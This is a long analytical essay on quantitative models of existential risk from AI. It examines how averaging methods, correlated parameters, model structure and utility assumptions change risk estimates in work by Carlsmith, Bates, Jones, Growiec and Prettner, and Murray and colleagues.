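Commenters on Bates's essay mainly disagreed about which average should guide a bet. A critic proposed an example with two coins. Coin A is fair. If it lands heads, coin B has a 99% chance of heads, and if it lands tails, coin B has a 1% chance of heads. Before either flip, B has a 50% chance of heads, which is the ordinary mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the chances of heads and tails would not add up to 100%.

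Bates replied that the essay had used the geometric mean of odds. In the coin example, the odds are 99 and 1/99, so their geometric mean is 1 and the probability is 50%, as it should be. The critic accepted this and turned to a lopsided case. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The ordinary mean is 25%, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20, or $5. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would imply an expected loss of $11. Someone who refused such bets on those grounds would give up an average of $5 each time.

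Bates's own results show the same problem. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Several of the critics thought the geometric mean of odds was a good default for combining different forecasters' opinions. If three people give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%, whereas the ordinary mean of their probabilities is 3.4% and comes mostly from the first person. Opinions are evidence about a probability, not a list of possible worlds with known chances, so it is reasonable not to let the highest opinion dominate. The 1.6% could be read as a pooled judgment of this kind, but the 5,000 judgments in the pool are synthetic, each assembled from different people's answers, and almost every real respondent put the overall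 risk above 1.6%.

The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to answers near zero. A single answer of 0% makes the mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Bates avoided this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, which oddly made an answer of 99.9% count as more confident than one of 100%. Removing the most extreme answers to each question in a later test raised the figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

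Bates conceded in the comments that there might be no principled reason to prefer one average to the other. The reply to the critics was that the distribution matters more than any single number, which hides it. Suppose an estate agent says that houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% chance and the rest have 1%. The average may still be 10%, but no house has a 10% risk. Everyone should find out who wired their house. Owners of Smith houses should then replace the wiring or sell, while other owners need to do very little.

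This is a good reason to look for information. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses, and a fire in the first year would raise the probability that he wired this one to 92%. The argument works because whether Smith did the wiring determines the risk, and someone can check whether he did.

The survey doesn't identify any such fact. One critic pointed out that a 10% risk can equally well be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. We can't tell from the survey answers which of these descriptions is right. If every respondent thought survival depended on a fair coin toss in 2040, they would all answer 50%. They would give the same answer if they all saw an even chance that alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) is very easy or nearly impossible, but only in this second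 case would they have a reason to investigate which world we live in. Bates's distribution shows how much people disagree, which doesn't establish that half of all possible worlds are safe.

### Steps with shared causes

Uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged only if the uncertain steps are independent. Suppose two steps each have an average probability of 0.5, but a shared factor sets both probabilities to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. Once those probabilities are fixed, the steps happen independently.

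| | Steps vary independently | Both low or both high |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps happen | 0.25 | (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
| At least one happens | 0.75 | (0.19 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.59 |

The shared cause raises the risk by nearly two thirds if catastrophe requires both steps, and lowers it by about a fifth if either step is enough. Each step is as likely as before, but the two now tend to happen or fail together, which makes it more likely that both happen and more likely that neither does.

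Bates called the sampling method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Another critic gave an extreme example in which Aida assigns 10% to each of the six steps and Bjorn assigns 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead mixes their answers step by step, giving each person equal weight, each step averages 54.5% and the overall risk is only 2.6%.

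The survey shows a milder form of this. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary mean of the products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% after mixing. The geometric mean of odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6% after mixing. Bates considered this change too small to undermine the method when the estimates span orders of magnitude. Under the ordinary mean, however, the difference is nearly half of the higher risk estimate.

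Whether to keep that correlation depends on what produced it. Someone who expects AI to be unusually powerful has good reason to assign high probabilities to several steps, since a more powerful system would be more tempting to deploy and harder to contain. Mixing that person's answers with other people's removes a justified correlation. But some respondents may be pessimistic about every question, or may forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and in those cases mixing removes some of the error.

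### Other routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes in which all six steps occur. He acknowledged that this makes it a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

He also worried that people rarely assign very high probabilities to anything, and that adding steps therefore lowers the final estimate. As a check, he shortened the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He did not consider this strong evidence, since he had become used to thinking in six steps.

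Other critics thought the estimate should multiply the steps needed for survival rather than those needed for catastrophe. Nate Soares, who expects AI to cause a catastrophe by default, lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With the steps arranged this way, uncertainty about them raises the median risk instead of lowering it. If survival requires six things that each have a 60% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 95.3%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 20% or 100%, the median risk rises to 99.2%, while the mean stays at 95.3%. The uncertainty can therefore look reassuring or alarming depending on how the steps are arranged, but it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe in either case.

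The choice between the two arrangements changes that probability because it is a choice between models. Under the averaging rule, someone who gives four fifths of the weight to Carlsmith's 5% estimate and one fifth to a model with an 80% estimate should expect a 20% risk. One critic proposed doing this formally, with a survey to set the weights. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure deserved its own analysis, but thought that people who believed in many routes to catastrophe should publish a model with numbers. A literature search had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that used different numbers in it.

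Respondents seem to have had other routes in mind. When Bates asked them directly for the overall risk, their answers pooled to 23.2%. Multiplying each person's own six answers and then pooling the results in the same way gives 2.3%, a tenth as much. Either respondents left room for catastrophes outside the six steps, or they gave step probabilities that they didn't really believe. Bates thought that the direct answers agreed well with the six steps, but he compared them with 18.7%, which comes from pooling each step across respondents before multiplying.

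### A race between catastrophe and alignment

Bates's second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's contest, argued that researchers had spent too much effort on the numbers in Carlsmith's model and too little on its structure. To show how much structure can matter, Bates changed one assumption. Carlsmith's model ignores the order of events, but order matters because an AI can't destroy the world if alignment has already been solved or a nuclear war has happened first.

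The new model was a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and some unrelated disaster. Each had a probability of happening and a date when it would happen. Bates fixed the probabilities at their means and drew only the dates at random from the survey. The risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, but the total risk of disaster fell by less, because part of the difference shifted to other disasters.

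In this model, uncertainty about the dates lowers the ordinary mean of the risk as well as the median. The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. If every date is fixed at its median, alignment is always solved a few years too late to prevent catastrophe. If the dates can vary, it is sometimes solved in time, which lowers the risk. The effect would reverse if the median date for alignment came first. With a median of 2050, for example, fixed dates would give zero risk, and the same uncertainty would raise it.

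The result also depends on treating alignment as one event that removes all danger, which Bates recognised as a simplification. Even so, changing one structural assumption altered the ordinary mean by about a third, while independent uncertainty about the step probabilities had left it unchanged.

### Quantitative models since 2025

Experts disagree about the probability of losing control of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the choice of average still matters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Since some researchers answered 0%, their geometric mean of odds would be zero without an adjustment like Bates's. The AI models' estimates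 were much closer together, with a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, so the choice hardly matters for them. But the models learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

Recent work on risk modelling offers better tools for uncertain inputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Monte Carlo simulation, which draws inputs at random many times to find the range of results, and Bayesian methods, which update expert judgments as new test results arrive. For inputs that move together, it discusses copulas, functions that describe how quantities depend on one another separately from how each one varies. It warns that the right copula can be difficult to choose. The choice can greatly change the estimate, as in the two-step example above, where the same average probabilities gave a risk of 25% or 41% depending on how the steps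 were related.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to nine types of cyberattack. For each, they estimated yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how the factors would change with AI systems that reach given scores on two tests of hacking skill. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage. Systems that could reliably complete every task in the two tests would raise it significantly further.

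Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one type of attack, in two rounds separated by a discussion. Each expert gave a central value and a range for every factor. The simulation drew all the factors from one expert at a time and then combined the results across experts. It therefore never multiplied one expert's number of attackers by another's probability of success, whereas Bates's method would have. The mean of the combined distribution is the ordinary mean of the experts' expected damages.

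The experts' estimates varied much more for the numbers of attackers and attempts and for the damage than for the probabilities of success. A probability can't exceed 1, but the other three factors have no fixed maximum. Uncertainty about these three could raise expected loss considerably, depending on whether the experts' central values are medians or means. Suppose an expert's median is 100 attackers, with a 90% range from 10 to 1,000. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 266. If attempts and damage are equally uncertain and all three factors are independent, the expected damage is about 19 times the result of multiplying the medians. If the experts' central values are already means, the uncertainty adds nothing to the estimate.

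For the other types of attack, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of human experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the experts', but their estimates of AI's effect on the unbounded factors were often smaller. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI, and gave a lower total risk. The risk can therefore look lower and more certain merely because a language model supplied the numbers.

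The nine models cover different types of attack rather than offering rival accounts of the same one, so the simulation captures uncertainty about the numbers much better than uncertainty about the models' structure. Experts reviewed the list of attacks and the baseline figures, but that doesn't give a probability that the four factors leave something out. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet, and published them partly so other experts could say which ones they dispute.

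## Jones's model of AI growth against extinction

Carlsmith and Bates estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is and treated the loss from it as fixed. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated the size of that loss by comparing it with the economic growth that AI might bring. He later published the work in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His model can test the premise that losses are bounded below but unbounded above.

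### How long to run the AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, so it ends at exp(gT) times today's level. The AI also brings a hazard rate δ, the chance per year that it kills everyone, given that it hasn't yet done so. Humanity therefore survives with probability exp(−δT). To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount for ever.

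Jones scores death as zero. If u(c) is a year's wellbeing at consumption c, expected wellbeing is proportional to exp(−δT)u(c). Running the AI slightly longer adds to u(c) at the rate gcu′(c), where u′ is marginal utility, and puts u(c) at risk at the rate δu(c). A planner who wants the highest expected wellbeing therefore stops when

u(c) / (cu′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, which is about 6 times average consumption of about $40,000.

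Jones then chooses utility curves that reproduce this figure. With today's consumption set at 1, utility is 6 + log c in the logarithmic case, 7 − 1/c when relative risk aversion η is 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when η is 3. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| Risk aversion η | Years of AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Probability of extinction |
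|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold before that value reaches 10. The planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction for that growth. When η is 2, the value of a year of life rises linearly with consumption, and it reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%.

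If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on under any of the three curves. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration.

The simple model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, allowed for 2% growth in years without AI, so extinction also destroys growth that would have happened anyway. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner stops using AI altogether.

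### A single gamble, and longer lives

Jones's second model includes this ordinary growth. Society either continues at 2% a year or adopts AI permanently and grows at 10%. Adoption carries a single, immediate probability q of killing everyone. The planner adopts AI if q is below a cutoff, and Jones calculated that cutoff for several cases:

| Risk aversion η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
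|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η = 2, the yearly score is 7 − 1/c, which approaches 7 as consumption grows. Jones discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, made up of a 1% annual death rate and another 1% for impatience net of births, so a constant score of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, the 1/c term shrinks by 2% a year, so the future is worth 350 − 1/0.04, or 325. Infinite consumption therefore raises the value of the future by less than 8%, and the planner should refuse it if the extinction risk exceeds 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

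Lower mortality has a much larger effect. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", whereas extra consumption soon adds little to wellbeing.

This result also assumes that extinction is equivalent to many individual deaths. To Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Lashkari (2023) raises the same doubt in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

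### Whether wellbeing has a ceiling

The curve 7 − 1/c never reaches 7, however large c becomes. Utility has such a ceiling whenever η is above 1, even though consumption can grow without limit. When η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and points out that much of economics uses values above 1.

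Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, infers lower values of η from how much the value of life rises with income. In Jones's framework, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by (η + 1/6)%. The 1/6 appears because a year of life is now valued at six times consumption. Studies comparing different incomes put the rise at 0.5 to 1%, so η should be roughly 0.3 to 0.8, a range in which wellbeing has no ceiling.

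If η is 0.5, the curve that matches Jones's figure of 6 is 4 + 2√c. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, expected wellbeing then keeps rising the longer the AI runs. After 200 years, humanity has a 14% chance of having survived, but expected wellbeing is about 1,000 times today's. The planner therefore never stops the AI, and the chance of survival approaches zero. Studies of people with ordinary incomes are weak evidence for this part of the curve, where consumption is 500 million times today's.

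Averaging over the possible utility curves doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose someone gives 99% of the weight to η = 2 and 1% to logarithmic utility. Infinite consumption has infinite value under the logarithmic curve, so its expected value is also infinite, and the average favours accepting any extinction risk below 100%. This infinite expectation comes from the good tail, whereas Weitzman's came from the bad tail and favoured caution.

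### The reference point for loss

With η at 2, the best possible future in Jones's model is worth 350 and extinction is worth zero. One can measure losses from the future without AI or from the best possible future:

| Outcome | Value | Loss, measured from the future without AI | Loss, measured from the best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 325 | 350 |
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | 0 | 25 |
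| AI, 10% growth | 342 | −17 | 8 |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | −25 | 0 |

Losses in the last column are bounded below at zero, as the argument from uncertainty requires. But the ceiling on wellbeing that creates this floor also limits the loss from extinction to 350. Relative to the future without AI, the largest possible gain is 25 and the largest possible loss is 325. The largest loss is thirteen times the largest gain, which is a good reason for caution, but both are finite.

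Moving the reference point adds 25 to every loss and changes no decision. On the first scale, accepting a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption has an expected loss of 10, compared with zero for doing without AI. On the second scale, the expected losses are 35 and 25, so the gamble is still worse by 10.

Logarithmic utility reverses the asymmetry. The future without AI is also worth 350 here, so extinction is a loss of 350, but the possible gains have no limit. Losses can't be measured from the best possible future because there isn't one. Measuring them from ever better futures would make the loss from extinction grow without limit, but the loss from continuing without AI would grow by the same amount.

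### Fates worse than extinction and futures without limit

People who study s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, believe that some outcomes would be worse than extinction. If they are right, the loss from extinction is not the largest possible loss. Losses would still have a limit if there are limits to how intense the suffering could be, how many beings could suffer and for how long, though that limit may be far greater than the loss from extinction.

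Jones's curve allows for outcomes worse than death. The score 7 − 1/c becomes negative when consumption falls below a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year. At 1% of today's average, it is −93 a year. If AI left people alive but permanently destitute, the loss would have no upper bound, because the score falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones considers only extinction, so he doesn't use this part of the curve. That part is also implausible, since many people live on less than $5,700 a year and still value their lives.

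Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, rule out outcomes worse than death by assumption. In their model, anyone whose consumption falls below subsistence dies, and utility above subsistence is never lower than the zero they assign to death. They mention suffering in a dystopian world run by AI as a possible side effect of growth, but they count it as a cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment and don't give it a negative value.

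The ceiling also disappears if the future has unlimited value. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, the future has infinite value if humanity never dies out, but finite value if it ends at any date. Jones compares this with the view in philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). When η is 2 and AI doesn't affect mortality, lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% cuts the extinction risk that is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

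But a future of unlimited value can also justify very large risks. If AI halves mortality in the same example, the effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. A constant stream of wellbeing becomes eleven times as valuable, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 91%. As the rate with AI approaches zero, the value of the future grows without limit with AI but stays finite without it, so the planner would accept almost any risk. Jones assumes that births continue at the same rate, so part of the gain comes from a growing population, but he gets a similar result without permanent population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, someone who values total wellbeing without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

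### Doubt about the hazard rate

In the second model, expected wellbeing is linear in q, so only the mean of q matters. The first model differs because the uncertain quantity is the hazard rate δ, and the probability of extinction, 1 − exp(−δT), is concave in δ. Its slope, T exp(−δT), falls as δ rises because there is less survival probability left to lose.

Suppose the hazard rate is known to be 1% a year. The probability of catastrophe within a century is then 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the probability is half of 1 − exp(−2), or 43%. The mean hazard rate is the same in both cases, but uncertainty about the rate lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost a third. Over short periods, the probability is nearly proportional to the hazard rate, so the effect is small.

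| Period | Hazard rate known to be 1% | Equally likely to be 0% or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.995% | 0.990% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 years | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| 500 years | 99.3% | 50.0% |

The risk per year also falls over time, even though neither possible rate changes. Surviving a century is much more likely if the rate is 0% than if it is 2%, so survivors should raise their credence in the zero rate from 50% to 88%. Their average hazard rate is then 0.24% a year.

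This reduction applies to someone who starts from an average hazard rate. An expert's 43% probability of catastrophe within a century may already allow for doubt about the rate. Converting the 43% into a constant rate gives 0.57% a year, which understates the first-year risk if the expert thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%.

With a constant hazard rate δ, expected survival time is 1/δ. This, by contrast, is convex in δ, so uncertainty about the rate raises it. A known rate of 1% a year gives an expected survival time of 100 years. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the expected time is the average of 200 and 67 years, or 133 years. If there is any chance that the rate is zero, the expected time is infinite.

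Discounting keeps the value of the future finite. With a discount rate of 2% and an annual extinction rate of δ, a constant level of wellbeing for as long as humanity survives is worth 1/(0.02 + δ) years of that wellbeing. This is 33.3 years if δ is known to be 1%, and 37.5 years on average if δ is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. A perfectly safe future is worth 50 years, so uncertainty about δ lowers the expected loss from this extinction risk from 16.7 to 12.5 years. But it raises the expected loss from a separate catastrophe that ended humanity today, such as a nuclear war, from 33.3 to 37.5 years, because the future that would be lost might have been long.

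Weitzman used the same mathematics in 1998 for uncertain discount rates. The value today of a payment in t years is proportional to exp(−rt), where r is the discount rate, and exp(−rt) is convex in r. If the rate is known to be 4% a year, $1,000 paid in a century is worth $18 today. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% throughout, the expected value is $184, the same as at a known rate of 1.7%. Over longer periods the equivalent rate approaches 1%, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing. Growiec and Prettner observe that a constant hazard rate has the same effect as an addition to the discount rate. Uncertainty about either rate therefore gives the distant future more weight.

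The same doubt leads Jones's planner to take more risk. Under logarithmic utility with 10% growth, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the hazard rate is known to be 1%. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the best running time rises to about 56 years, and the accepted probability of extinction rises from 33% to 41%. Doubt about mortality has a similar effect in the second model. The risk worth taking for longer life alone is 25% if AI is certain to lower the death rate to 0.5%, but 33% if AI might lower it to either 0% or 1%.

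Uncertainty about growth can reduce the expected benefit of the AI. When η is 2, the yearly shortfall in wellbeing from its upper bound is 1/c, or exp(−gT). This is convex in g, so uncertainty about g raises the average shortfall. After ten years, the shortfall is 0.37 if growth is certain to be 10%, but averages 0.57 if growth is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Under logarithmic utility, wellbeing is linear in g, so the same uncertainty doesn't change expected wellbeing.

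### Why Growiec and Prettner are more cautious

Growiec and Prettner use a model much like Jones's second one but find that a planner should accept far less risk. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and η is 1.5. The planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction of at most 0.28%. With the same growth and discounting, other values of η give very different limits:

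| Risk aversion η | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00115% |

When η is 2, Jones's planner would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction, about 4,000 times the risk Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept, and for a smaller increase in growth. Almost all of the gap comes from how the two models value a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption for every η. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence and derive the value of a year of life from that. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, so a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption when η is 1, 430 when η is 1.5, and 47,000 when η is 2.

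These values are hard to defend as descriptions of how people behave. They imply that subsistence for someone who consumes $40,000 a year is about 85 cents a year. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the acceptable risk in their main case would be about 6%. At 16 times subsistence, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and the acceptable risk would be about 16%. Conversely, in Jones's model with 10% growth and η at 1.5, raising the value of a year of life from 6 to 430 years of consumption lowers the cutoff from about 10% to 0.2%.

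A higher value might still be right for extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to humanity, because others can have children and continue the species. This is a reason to count extinction as worse than the sum of individual deaths, but the figure of 430 comes only from the subsistence level they chose, not from this argument.

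They also doubt that the people who decide whether to deploy AI will be as risk-averse as the public. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to gamble, or may feel that competition forces them to. So they include low values of η, even though they consider values above 1 more realistic.

They write that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk because it cares more about the growth that follows. This holds in their results when η is 1, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. But when η is 1.5, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to that ceiling anyway, so a patient planner gains little by getting there sooner.

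Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later, whereas Jones's risk is immediate. Later extinction might happen because an AI begins with good goals but fails to correct them as circumstances change, or because growth slowly produces dangerous side effects. In their main case, when extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner accepts AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the AI takes control. Raising growth from 30% to 40% shortens this minimum delay by only two years. If the hazard rate rises with consumption but levels off, the planner accepts a maximum of about 0.009% a year. If it keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects AI unless consumption has almost no effect on the rate.

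Growiec and Prettner also differ from Jones by leaving reduced mortality out of their main results. Including it raised Jones's cutoffs to between 25 and 30%. They agree that lower mortality would favour AI, but they do not assume it because AI could also make other disasters more likely, for example by helping people design deadly pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier.

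## Jones's model of spending to reduce AI risk

Jones earlier modeled whether faster growth is worth a risk of extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. Both models value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

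The working paper dates from March 2025, and Jones later published it as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Jones concludes in both versions that, in most of the cases considered, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk.

### The best level of spending

Society spends a share x of its income on safety for T years. At the end of that period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). With income set at 1, the planner chooses x to maximise

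u(1 − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the wellbeing that consumption brings, V is the wellbeing people would enjoy in the rest of their lives, and β discounts it to the present. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, N is the population (set to 1), and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α using a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. This gives αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

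| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Relative risk aversion is 2, and future generations count for nothing in the baseline. At the best x, the wellbeing lost by spending slightly more equals the wellbeing gained from the lower risk:

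1/(1 − x)² = αNφδ₀v exp(−αNx),

where v is today's value of the life at stake. It is about 122 years of consumption rather than 180, because people will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and Jones discounts those years by 1% a year. At the baseline values, the right side is 4.23 exp(−6.93x). The two sides are equal when x is 0.158, so the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If δ₀ were below about 0.24%, the right side would be less than 1 even at x = 0, and the planner would spend nothing.

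### Ten million simulations

Jones then drew the five parameters at random 10 million times and found the best level of spending for each draw. The average was 8.1% of GDP, about half the baseline figure. The best level was zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

A small part of the fall comes from changes in the parameters' averages, not from uncertainty. The period averages 12.5 years in the draws instead of 10, and ξ averages 49.5% instead of 50%. With every parameter at the mean of its range, the equation gives 14.4%.

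The rest comes from how the best spending responds to each parameter. The table below changes one parameter at a time, using two values equally far from its baseline. The last column gives the best spending for a planner who must choose without knowing which value is right.

| Parameter | Two values | Best spending for each | Average of the two | Best single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 0% or 2% | 0% or 23.2% | 12% | 15.8% |
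| Share that money can remove | 20% or 80% | 5.9% or 20.8% | 13% | 15.8% |
| Value of a life | $5m or $15m | 8.3% or 20.2% | 14% | 15.8% |
| Share eliminated by a year's GDP | 20% or 80% | 7.2% or 12.5% | 10% | 11.6% |

Optimal spending rises with the risk, but more and more slowly, because each extra dollar removes less risk and takes away consumption that people value more. The curve is therefore concave over most of the range, so spreading the risk out lowers average optimal spending. Because spending can't fall below zero, the curve bends upward at the lowest risks, but too little to offset the concavity. The planner spends less than 15.8% if spending does little to reduce the risk, and also if it is so effective that a smaller budget is enough.

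### Averaging best choices or choosing once

The average of 8.1% is for a planner who learns the true parameters before deciding, but governments have to choose without knowing them. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. If the planner learns which it is before deciding, they will spend either nothing or 23.2%, an average of 11.6%. Otherwise they should spend 15.8%, the same as if the risk were known to be 1%.

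This is because expected wellbeing is linear in δ₀. It is also linear in φ and in the value of life, so independent uncertainties about these three don't change the best single choice, just as they didn't change the average risk in Carlsmith's model. Correlated uncertainties can change it. Suppose money can remove either 75% of a 0.5% risk or 25% of a 1.5% risk, with equal probability. The mean risk is still 1% and the mean share is still 50%, but the removable risk is 0.375% in both cases instead of 0.5%, and the best level of spending falls to 12.7%. Such a correlation would arise if AI were more dangerous because it was harder to control.

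Solving Jones's equation once for all the draws together, with independent parameters, gives spending of 10.6% of GDP. Jones also ran the simulations with δ₀ between 0 and 10%.

| Calculation | Risk between 0 and 2% | Risk between 0 and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter at its mean | 14.4% | 28.9% |
| One choice made under uncertainty | 10.6% | 27.3% |
| Average of the best choices | 8.1% | 20.7% |

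Within each column, uncertainty about the risk lowers the best spending. The jump from 8.1% to 20.7% is not evidence against this, because the wider range also raises the mean risk from 1% to 5%, which doubles the best spending even when nothing is uncertain.

Climate economists have met the same problem. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that in simulations like these only the modeller is uncertain, not the policymaker in the model. Such simulations show how sensitive a result is to its assumptions, which was one of Jones's purposes, but the average of the best policies they produce is not the best policy under uncertainty. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, found that this average can even give the wrong sign for the effect of uncertainty.

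### Doubt about whether the spending works

Nearly all of the fall from 14.4% to 10.6% comes from uncertainty about effectiveness, α, which enters the risk function through an exponential. If αNx is 1, the spending leaves exp(−1), or 37%, of the removable risk. If αNx is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the spending leaves 61% or 22%, for an average of 41%. The exponential is convex, so uncertainty about α raises the expected loss at any given level of spending.

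Yet the same doubt is a reason to spend less. The gain from a small proportional increase in spending is proportional to αNx exp(−αNx), whose expected value falls from 0.37 to 0.32 in this example. At Jones's baseline, if αN is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its usual value, the best spending falls from 15.8% to 14.3%. The economist William Brainard reached a similar result for monetary policy in 1967. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England paper, also found that, in a model of the British economy, policymakers should respond less strongly to shocks when they doubt the effect of their actions, but that uncertainty that merely adds to the outcome doesn't change the best response.

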